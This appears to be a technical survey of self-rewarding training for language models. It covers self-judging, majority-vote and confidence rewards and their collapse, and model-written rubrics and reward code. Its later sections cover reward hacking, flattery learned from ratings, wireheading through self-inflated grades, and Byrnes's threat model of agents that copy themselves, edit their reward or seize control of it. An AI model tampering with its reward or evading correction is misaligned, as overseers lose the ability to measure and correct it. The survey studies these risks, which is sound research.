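Yuan and colleagues argue that models which surpass people will need better feedback than people can give. A model might provide it if recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, a network recognised valid routes almost perfectly but could not write any. However, that network had learned from correctly labelled routes, and a model that judges its own answers has no such labels.

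Without specific training, models are often poor at finding their own mistakes. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model alternates between solving a maths problem and criticising its steps. When the reward covered only answers and format, the model caught 21.2% of its wrong answers. A reward for the critiques raised its detection of faulty steps from 31.6% to 57.3%. Even then, using the critiques as an additional reward for each step brought no robust gains. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in maths, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

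A judge can be useful without being very accurate, because a modest advantage over guessing can improve the policy over thousands of pairs. The final judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* agreed with GPT-4 on 57% of the pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, where guessing would give 50%. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its ranking of the two 64.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

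A better judge helps more, though. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judgement with AutoJ-13B, a separate model built for judging, both ordinary and temporal self-rewarding improved. The smaller AutoJ-6B did about as well as self-judgement. In the first round of the meta-rewarding experiment, a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than self-judgement, perhaps because it favoured longer answers.

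A model can get outside evidence for judging its own answers at low cost. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* that purely self-generated signals are often unstable and tend to drift. In their method, a stronger model answers each prompt once, and the small model sees that answer when it scores its own candidates. For 1,000 prompts with eight candidates each, this takes 1,000 requests to the stronger model, while having it score every candidate would take 8,000. In their tests, the method did better than using the stronger model as the judge, at the same cost or less.

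A reference answer can expose an error that the policy and judge share. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe during pregnancy. Its answers will usually repeat this, and as judge it will mark down the occasional answer that gives the correct warning. DPO then makes the warning rarer. Scoring each answer 11 times averages out random variation in the verdicts, but the error affects all 11 scores.

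## Confidence and agreement as the reward

The training software computes intrinsic rewards from the policy's own probabilities, or from how often its sampled answers agree, so nobody has to label answers or write a prompt for a judge. Developers who use them assume that a model is more likely to be right when it is confident or consistent.

### Two families of formulas

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare the main versions. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The first family measures confidence. For a response of n tokens, let π_t be the policy's probabilities for the token at position t, and y_t the token it picked there:

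| Confidence reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | π_1(y_1) · π_2(y_2) · … · π_n(y_n) |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) · Σ log π_t(y_t) |
| Negative entropy | −(1/n) · Σ H(π_t) |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) · Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) |

H is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. U gives every token the same probability, so self-certainty measures how far the policy is from guessing at random.

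The first two rewards depend on the token the policy picked, and the last two depend on the whole distribution at each position. Suppose the policy gives 408 a probability of 0.99 as the answer to 17 × 24, but writes 409. The sequence probability is much lower than if it had written 408, but the entropy and self-certainty at that position are the same.

The second family measures agreement. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the policy writes several responses to a problem, and software extracts their final answers and uses the most common one as the label. If eight responses give 408 four times, 398 three times and 418 once, the four with 408 score 1 and the others score 0. This is usually called majority voting, although the winning answer may have much less than half the votes. EMPO, a softer version, groups answers by meaning and rewards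 each response with its group's share of the responses, here 0.5 for 408 and 0.375 for 398.

Voting requires answers that software can compare. This is easy for numbers but harder for open-ended writing, since two good apologies to a professor may share almost no sentences.

### How voting sharpens the policy

Majority voting gives every response a reward of 1 or 0, which simplifies the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. If p is the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer, its new value is

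p′ = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

The odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. With β = 1 and an initial share of 40%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a share of 64%. If the new policy then becomes the reference model and the majority vote is repeated, the share rises to 83%, and after a third round to 93%.

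He and colleagues prove this as a theorem, assuming that the most common answer to a problem stays the same throughout training and that every update makes it more probable. The probability of that answer then converges to 1. The solutions that lead to it keep their relative probabilities, so in theory the policy can still reach the answer in different ways. The "endogenous reward", by contrast, also favours the most probable wording.

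The theorem gives the rate of convergence as exp(−1/β), or 0.37 at β = 1. Once the combined share of all other answers is small, each round multiplies it by this factor. In the example, that share falls from 60% to 36%, 17% and then 7%, so the factor starts at 0.59 and falls towards 0.37.

That rate holds only if every round reaches the optimum, whereas a real training step covers part of the distance. If each step covers at least a fraction η of it, the factor tends to a value no higher than

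1 − η · (1 − exp(−1/β))

With η = 0.1 and β = 1 this is 0.94, so the other answers lose about 6% of their share per step instead of 63%. The fraction η also has to stay above a fixed minimum. The theorem's main statement requires only that the majority share rise at every step, which isn't enough, because a share that went from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, with each gain half the last, would rise forever without passing 0.50. The proof in the appendix adds the missing condition.

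In a small test, He and colleagues got results consistent with the theorem. They trained a model on each of four maths problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. On one problem, the most common answer rose from 15% of responses to 40% in ten steps and 99% in fifty. On another, it started below 7% and also reached 99%. The most common answer stayed the same throughout training.

The proof for the confidence rewards is only a sketch. It assumes that more probable responses earn more reward, which is true of sequence probability. The paper concedes that self-certainty lacks this property, and the example of 409 suggests that token entropy does too. The claim that every intrinsic reward sharpens the policy therefore rests partly on experiments.

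### What the theorem predicts for accuracy

Suppose a model faces ten problems. On six of them, the right answer is the most common and makes up 50% of responses. On the other four, a wrong answer is the most common and the right one makes up 20%. A single response is correct 38% of the time on average. Complete sharpening raises accuracy to 100% on the first six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, for an average of 60%.

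Training on votes would thus make one response as accurate as a vote among many, so users would no longer need to pay for the extra samples. Under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy would then level off rather than fall, so a later decline means that at least one assumption has failed.

### Rise and collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on the true answers, and tested the resulting models on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority voting did as well as the true answers or slightly better. Later, the voting reward kept rising while the accuracy of the majority-vote labels and the test results declined.

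Training eventually failed under nearly all the tested settings for sampling temperature, number of responses per vote, KL penalty and number of updates per batch of responses. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Training became less stable when more responses voted on each problem's answer. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the most common answer more reliably, but it also pushes the model towards that answer more consistently.

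A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. attribute this to a conflict between the penalty and the reward. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was far too weak. At this β, the odds of the majority answer can grow by a factor of exp(200) under the formula, even if the reference model never changes. Keeping an answer that starts at 40% probability from rising above 64% would take β = 1.

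The five rewards they tested failed in different ways:

- Sequence probability led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
- Average log-probability and negative entropy led to repetition. A response of 100 such tokens has an average log-probability of −0.105. Appending 300 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.999 raises it to −0.027.
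- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

### The run in which every answer was zero

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to every question.

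One question was how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a given concentration. The policy correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the sampled responses to each question agreed on 0, so both answers received the full reward.

Voting treats each problem separately, but the policy uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes 0 more likely on one question can make it more likely on others, and a policy that always answers 0 gets perfect agreement on every question. The most common answer to most of these questions was presumably not 0 at the start, so the theorem's first assumption must have failed. The four-problem test could not have revealed this, because it trained on one problem at a time.

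When all the responses in a group score 1, every advantage in GRPO is zero, so the reward provides no gradient. Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards its earlier behaviour.

In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and then kept the labels fixed. This helps to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of labels that change with the policy. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse at 50% or more. A vote that is often wrong may therefore do less damage than one the policy can shift. The comparison isn't clean, because the remaining labels were true and gave the policy outside evidence that a vote lacks.

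Training on fixed labels can also collapse. In one run, He and colleagues labelled 1,024 problems with a single set of votes and made 1,024 updates without voting again. The reward reached its maximum and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. However, these updates also reused responses from the initial policy, which may have contributed to the collapse. In separate experiments, heavy reuse was enough to cause collapse within 20 steps.

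### Which models hold out

The model matters as much as the reward. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable, unless the model would have collapsed in a longer run.

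Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model trained extensively on mathematical text. Self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried, although it was among the more durable rewards in the study by He and colleagues. The latter study tuned the settings for each reward separately, which may explain the difference.

Earlier training can change whether majority voting works as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 problems with verified reasoning. After this, majority voting produced substantial gains. It did not help when the fine-tuning used the same problems with only their final solutions. Outside evidence still mattered, but the model received it before reinforcement learning.

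He et al. suggest using collapse to test how well a model would respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Applying the test requires knowing the true answers, although the researchers say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those that the true answers would give.

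### Small datasets and test-time training

Collapse seems to require a fairly large set of training problems. He et al. trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. They repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with different random seeds and got the same pattern.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits the explanation, but a twofold difference seems small given that one run stayed stable and the other collapsed.

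The finding supports test-time training, in which developers train a model on the questions it has to answer, without knowing the answers. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a school competition, improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024, a harder competition, without collapse. The model doesn't need to remain useful indefinitely in this setting, so developers can stop training once the votes settle.

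What the model learns is less clear. In a further test, the researchers trained it on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, all the voted labels were still wrong. Accuracy on both competitions improved anyway, so the gains can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems. One possible explanation, from earlier work the paper cites, is that the first training steps mostly teach a model to present its answers in the expected format.

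Training on individual problems gave similar results. He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, with average log-probability as the reward, then checked the answer it gave when always picking the most probable token. For 22 problems, training only made the model more confident and didn't change whether its answer was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

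The researchers also used the two corrected problems to test transfer. They trained the model on six other problems, on which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong, and it began to solve both test problems. This result may not extend to problems in general, because the two test problems were unusually easy to correct: training on these two problems alone had already led the model to the right answers.

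### What the guarantees guarantee

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They study repeated training in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. In each round, the policy generates n pairs of responses, and a variant of DPO trains it to match the difference in reward within each pair. They present this as an explanation of why self-rewarding language models improve, although in Yuan and colleagues' method the reward comes from a judgement the model writes rather than from a log-probability.

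They start with a negative result for a single round. In the worst case, a model that spreads its probability over many responses will often fail to settle on one. They measure this difficulty by κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that response has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. When κ₀ is about as large as n, no method of this kind can make failure rare in one round.

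For T rounds they prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

1/(γ · δ · √n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the next most likely one. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

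The definitions weaken this conclusion. The minimum c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and even after one round the second term is no larger than the first. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. The first term still depends on the starting model through c.

Long responses make the bound even less informative. If every token of the most likely response has a probability of 0.9, then 1/c is at least about 38,000 for a 100-token response and more than 10^45 for a 1,000-token one. Ignoring the other factors, n has to exceed 1/c before the bound falls below 100% and becomes informative.

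The sharpening theorem bounds how often the model lacks confidence in its own favourite response, whether or not that response is correct. A model that gives one false answer with near certainty therefore meets the guarantee. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as internal alignment that makes later learning efficient, but the later rounds use the same reward and bring in no new information about the task. Their result is compatible with the sharpening theorem, since both describe a policy that becomes confident in responses it already favoured.

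### Why a computed check escapes the limit

When a program verifies answers, the correct answer can gain probability even if it starts out rare. Suppose it has a 5% share and β is 1. Voting would reduce that share because a wrong answer is more common. A check that gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to others multiplies the correct answer's odds by 2.7 each round, so its share rises to 13%, 28%, 51% and 74% over four rounds. The mathematics is the same as in sharpening, but the answer being reinforced no longer depends on the policy's own answer probabilities.

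Rewarding answers that pass a check is practical where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues give the example of integration, where finding a formula can be hard but a program can test a proposed one by calculating its value at sample points. For theorems, a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. These checks stay equally reliable when the policy changes, and wrong answers earn no reward for agreeing with each other.

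Existing text can also supply outside evidence. Some methods hide the next part of a document and reward the model for predicting it correctly. Because the model did not write the document, it cannot raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. But the reward depends on matching the text, so the model is also rewarded for predicting any mistakes in it.

However, a check can reward a correct answer only if the policy sometimes writes one. If the policy finds one in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from most updates on that problem. A check can also accept a wrong answer, such as a program that passes every test case but fails on other inputs.

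The paper's experiment supports computed checks less than its argument does. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so a few lines of code could verify every solution. But the reward in the main test came from the policy's own verdict on its solution, a form of self-judgement. This reward worked much better than average log-probability. The accuracy of the verdicts fell around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting them, then recovered while true performance kept rising.

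The result also depended on the model and the prompt. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them. A program that does the arithmetic would not be sensitive to the prompt's wording.

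## Rewards that the model writes or revises during training

A judging prompt or a confidence formula stays the same for a whole training run, even when the policy supplies the scores. Some developers instead let a model write or revise the scoring rule during training. The model may write criteria for each question, code that computes the reward, or the tasks that are rewarded. A second training loop can adjust the reward's numerical parameters. Each of these methods needs a way to judge whether a new reward is better than the old one.

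### Principles for each question

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called DeepSeek-GRM. Given a question and one or more responses, the model writes its own principles for judging responses to that question, a critique based on those principles, and a score from 1 to 10 for each response. For the late assignment, the principles might be courtesy and a realistic new deadline.

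Reinforcement learning trains this reward model on data in which the best response is already labelled. An output receives a reward of 1 if it gives the labelled response the highest score, and −1 otherwise. Training therefore reinforces principles only when they lead to the labelled choice, however sensible they sound.

In a preliminary test, principles selected this way helped more than unselected ones. GPT-4o chose the better response in 76.1% of difficult chat comparisons without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written, and 77.8% with principles that had previously led to the labelled choice. Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones. The selection apparently used the labels of the test questions, so these figures show how much good principles can help, but not that a model can find them unaided.

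After training, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version that wrote no principles. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts, each with its own principles, raised the average to 71.0. The average reached 72.8 when a second model, trained to recognise outputs that match the labels, first discarded half the attempts. All of these benchmarks test how well the model ranks finished responses. Liu and colleagues leave using such scores to train a policy with reinforcement learning to future work.

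### Rubrics that change as the policy improves

A criterion can become useless during training. If every sampled letter already proposes a new deadline, they all earn the point for doing so, and the point has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revise the rubric at every step while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports from web searches. GPT-4.1 reads the model's responses to a question and the sources the model found, then proposes new criteria. Some reward newly discovered facts, and others penalise tricks such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. A smaller GPT model scores the responses on each criterion. The software deletes any criterion on which all responses score the same and, of the rest, keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. A separate set of criteria, written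 from a web search before training, stays in use throughout.

Standard deviation measures how well a criterion separates responses, not whether it matters. Suppose two of four reports use numbered headings and three cite a clinical trial. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.43, so the criterion about headings ranks higher. If all four reports include a warning, the criterion for it has a standard deviation of zero and is dropped. Later reports could then omit the warning without losing reward, unless the permanent set covers it or GPT-4.1 proposes the criterion again.

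Changing the rubric raised average performance by up to 2 points, and the gain grew over training. The scheme did not need a stronger model. The policy averaged 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it averaged 59.6 when the GPT models wrote and applied the criteria, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, did both.

*AMARIS* (2026) uses a prompt to set rules for how a model revises the reward criteria. If a report on the latest batch shows high rewards but generic outputs, the model must replace simple constraints, such as correct grammar, with harder goals, such as Socratic reasoning. It must also lower the weight of skills the policy has mastered and avoid drastic changes while learning is going well. The model chooses the new criteria, but the designers' instructions determine when the criteria change and in which direction.

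Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rubric writer as well. They add two small sets of trainable weights to one Qwen3 model, one for answering medical questions and one for writing rubrics. At each step, an outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every new rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its scores vary between answers;
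- how different its criteria are from one another;
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric supplied with the data;
- how much answers improve under the reference rubric after the policy revises them with the new one.

A second version removes the reference rubric. It drops the third part and measures improvement under the new rubric itself. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model were:

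| Stage or method | HealthBench (used in training) | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| Changing rubrics with a reference | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| Changing rubrics without a reference | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

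Without the reference, the model kept most of the gain on HealthBench but got worse on everything else. Fixed reference rubrics also did badly outside HealthBench, so the reference by itself doesn't explain the better result. Each experiment ran only once. Ding and colleagues call the second version fully self-supervised, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still decided whether each answer met each criterion. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged their evaluations, so the policy may have learned that judge's preferences.

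*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to one of many rubrics that could have applied. If so, averaging over several rubrics should help, unless they all omit the same thing.

### Reward code that has to produce a good agent

In robotics, a model can write the reward as a program. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, Eureka, in 2023. GPT-4 received a simulator's source code and a description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, and wrote several candidate reward functions. The software trained a separate policy on each one and measured its success with a task score F. GPT-4 then saw the results and wrote improved candidates. The software kept

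c⋆ = the candidate c with the highest F(π_c)

where π_c is the policy trained on reward code c. Suppose F counts full turns of the pen. If one candidate produces a policy that makes 3 turns and another a policy that makes 12, the second wins, however large or small the rewards were during training. A candidate gains nothing by giving out more points.

Eureka's code outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The method needs a training run for every candidate, which is practical in a fast simulator but would take a great deal of compute for a large language model. It also needs a good F. A count of turns, for example, doesn't measure strain on the motors. DrEureka, a 2024 successor for real robots, adds safety instructions to the prompt because behaviour that succeeds in simulation can be unsuitable for hardware. Where a task score was hard to write, Eureka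 replaced F with human judgement by having people watch the policies and describe what to change.

### Training the policy and its reward together

In Eureka, the reward stays fixed while each policy trains. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) instead alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer, using one Qwen3-8B model for both roles. The model spends 50 steps learning to write answers that score well under its rubrics, then 50 steps learning to write better rubrics. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubrics throughout.

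To train the rubric writer, the researchers need pairs of answers in which one is better. Their main source is the policy's own history, on the assumption that a recent answer is better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. If J is the judge's score under a new rubric, the rubric earns

0.7 · ( J(recent answer) − J(earlier answer) ) + 0.3 · (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

A valid rubric that gives the recent answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5 therefore earns 0.51. One that reverses the scores earns 0.09.

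This rule rewards any criterion that distinguishes new answers from old. If training has made answers longer, a criterion that favours thoroughness will distinguish them, and it will then reward the policy for writing even longer answers. The pair contains no evidence that readers prefer the longer answer. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* depends on a similar assumption, because it retrains an ordinary reward model on the policy's outputs from before and after an update.

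The EvoLM policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 59.7% for one trained on a Skywork reward model. However, the Skywork model ranked responses far more accurately on RewardBench 2, scoring 86.4% against 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics and small judge. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the policy overoptimising a reward that cannot adapt.

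Their other results suggest that adaptation accounts for little of it. When they trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, the policy still reached 68.3%. Rubrics from the untrained Qwen model gave 67.5%. Even with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge that scored below chance on RewardBench 2, the policy reached 67.9%. Differences of a point or two between policies are therefore weak evidence about rubric quality.

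The trained rubrics became more specific. For a geometry problem, one rubric gave 80% of the weight to the expected answer, an area of 144. A small judge can check this by comparing numbers, without following the reasoning. But if the rubric contains the wrong number, the judge will reward answers that match it.

### Tasks the model sets itself

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give a model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model writes a problem as the proposer, then writes N answers to it as the solver. The solver is rewarded for answers that match the majority vote. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, which is meant to select problems of moderate difficulty.

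With eight answers, the proposer gets no reward for a problem if all eight agree, because it is too easy, or if all eight differ, because it is too hard. It gets the full reward if four answers match. But the vote can't distinguish a hard problem from an ambiguous one. For example, "A train leaves at 5 and arrives at 7. How long is the trip?" could split the answers between 2 and 14 hours.

For programming, the proposer also writes five tests. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all. Suppose the solver writes a correct program. It passes all five tests if they are correct, and the proposer earns 0. But if one test is wrong, the program passes only four and the proposer earns 1, as if the problem had been usefully difficult.

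Models with 3 billion parameters improved all the same. The averages over three training runs, on problems with independently known answers or tests, were:

| Test | Before | Self-play | Reward for correct format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Programming | 32.0% | 39.1% | not tested |

On linear equations, learning the answer format accounts for about 11 of the 16 points gained. The multiplication result is stronger evidence that the model learned more than the format from problems it set itself. This fits the earlier findings that majority voting helps when the model's most common answer is usually right.

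### A second loop for the reward's parameters

Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh published a method in 2018 that adjusts a reward by calculus instead of by writing new text or code. The reward r_η has parameters η, and the policy has weights θ. An inner step improves the policy on the current reward:

θ′ = θ + α · ∇_θ E[ r_η(x, y) ],  with y drawn from π_θ

An outer step then changes the reward so that the updated policy does better on another objective, J:

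η′ = η + α_out · ∇_η J(θ′)

J need not contain η at all. The reward affects J only through the policy it produces, so the chain rule gives

∇_η J(θ′) = (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ · ∇_θ′ J(θ′)

The first factor measures how a change in the reward would have changed the policy update. The second measures how that change in the policy affects the outer objective, J. In the 2018 experiments, J was the game's score, and the inner step used that score plus the learned reward.

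In the earlier choice between a candid and a flattering response, the policy chooses candour with probability σ(θ). θ starts at 0, so this probability starts at 50%. The reward is η for candour and 0 for flattery, and η starts at 0. The first inner step leaves θ unchanged because both responses earn 0. J is 1 if the user's plan succeeds, which in this example happens only after a candid response. With α = 1, both factors in the chain rule are 0.25, so the gradient is 0.0625. An outer step of size 8 raises η to 0.5, and the next inner step raises the probability of candour to 53%.

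Now suppose J is the user's immediate rating, which is 1 for flattery and 0 for candour. The same calculation gives η = −0.5, and the policy learns to flatter, because the learned reward follows whichever outer objective the designers chose.

Such a reward can help because it gives feedback sooner than the outer objective does. In 2020, Zheng, Oh and colleagues evaluated the outer objective over an agent's whole period of learning, and the learned rewards came to encourage useful exploration. Differentiating through the policy's updates takes a lot of computation, so the method usually covers only a few of them. A reward whose benefits appear later may then look worthless. In 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind learned the rule that updates the agent, using an outer loop whose objective was performance in a set of environments.

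### The criterion one level up

Developers could add a third loop that revises J, but this loop would need an objective of its own. Every scheme described here has a criterion that the model doesn't revise during the run:

| Scheme | What changes | Fixed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Principles and critiques | Labels of the best response |
| Shao and colleagues | Rubrics | Spread of scores, with a permanent set of criteria |
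| *AMARIS* | Rubrics and their weights | The designers' instructions for revision |
| Ding and colleagues | The rubric writer | Formula for a rubric's reward, applied with an outside judge |
| Eureka | Reward code | Task score F |
| Li and colleagues | The rubric writer | Recent answers count as better; a frozen judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Problems and tests | Rules for agreement and for partial success |
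| Zheng, Oh and Singh | Reward parameters η | Outer objective J |

A fixed criterion is an outside check only if it can show that a reward has led to worse results. Labels and task scores can show this, but the spread of scores, the age of an answer and the level of agreement in a vote can all look satisfactory while quality falls.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a two-level reward of this kind in their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on real-world measurements such as exam results, profits or energy use. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and step counts.

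The agent would maximise this combination at the lower level, while the user's satisfaction would adjust it at the upper level. If the agent pushed for so many steps that the user became exhausted, the user's complaints would reduce the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning this way. In a podcast, Silver said that a system told to make paperclips could change course once it began to cause people distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

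In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for reinforcement-learning agents, rejects the plan. He first argues that a capable agent could satisfy each signal in ways the user would hate, such as attaching the step counter to a paint shaker or bribing whoever administers a language exam. Adding human feedback would give the agent another signal to exploit, since it could pressure the user into giving good ratings.

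Byrnes then supposes that the upper level chooses weights for 100 different signals. If every combination leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". His argument depends on every combination being dangerous, which he supports with examples and a challenge to name a reward he can't show to be dangerous. These don't prove the claim, but Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't specify a reward to test it on.

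A correct reward might not be enough either. Byrnes expects agents to choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in new situations. The actual reward corrects the estimate after ordinary mistakes, but if the agent has copied itself elsewhere or edited its reward function, the correction comes too late. Silver's paperclip example assumes that complaints arrive while people can still change the system. Byrnes agrees that developers can fix such faults in today's agents, but expects this to fail once agents can anticipate and prevent the fix.

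His argument is about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks the apparent kindness of current language models is some evidence of good behaviour, because they inherit much of it from human text. But he expects this to weaken as reinforcement learning contributes more of their abilities. He thinks a workable reward function probably exists, but says nobody has found one.

Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that exploiting rewards would also hold back capabilities. An agent that learns to write convincing but useless papers does not become a good researcher, the reader said, so developers might have to solve much of the problem before agents become dangerous. Byrnes replied that people could withhold the reward until they had seen a project work, for instance until it had earned money. He argued that this would train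 very capable agents without making them trustworthy, and would work until an agent could seize control of the reward.

They disagreed most about work whose success is hard to judge. The reader thought that in many fields, including research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Byrnes made an exception for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. An agent that earns its reward by convincing those experts could learn to produce persuasive proposals that don't work.

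## When the model can influence the reward it is trained on

A policy can raise its reward by doing better work or by interfering with how its work is measured. Researchers call this interference reward tampering or wireheading. The second name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. Tampering takes the least skill when the policy grades its own work and training uses that grade as the reward.

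### A grade that is also the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a lemma about this case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Inflating the grade always earns 1 and is always possible, while honest work earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. If γ is again the discount on later reward, a policy that inflates its grade at every step earns

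1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can earn more. A policy that works honestly for one step, then does whatever pays best, earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of inflating is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − ( r_task + γ/(1 − γ) ) = 1 − r_task

Inflating the reward beats honest work by at least 0.2 when honest work earns 0.8, and by at least 0.9 when the task is so hard that honest work earns 0.1.

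The lemma concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. To see what training does find, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- an outside score was the reward, and the model gave no grade;
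- the model graded its answer, but the outside score was still the reward;
- the model graded its answer, and that grade was the reward.

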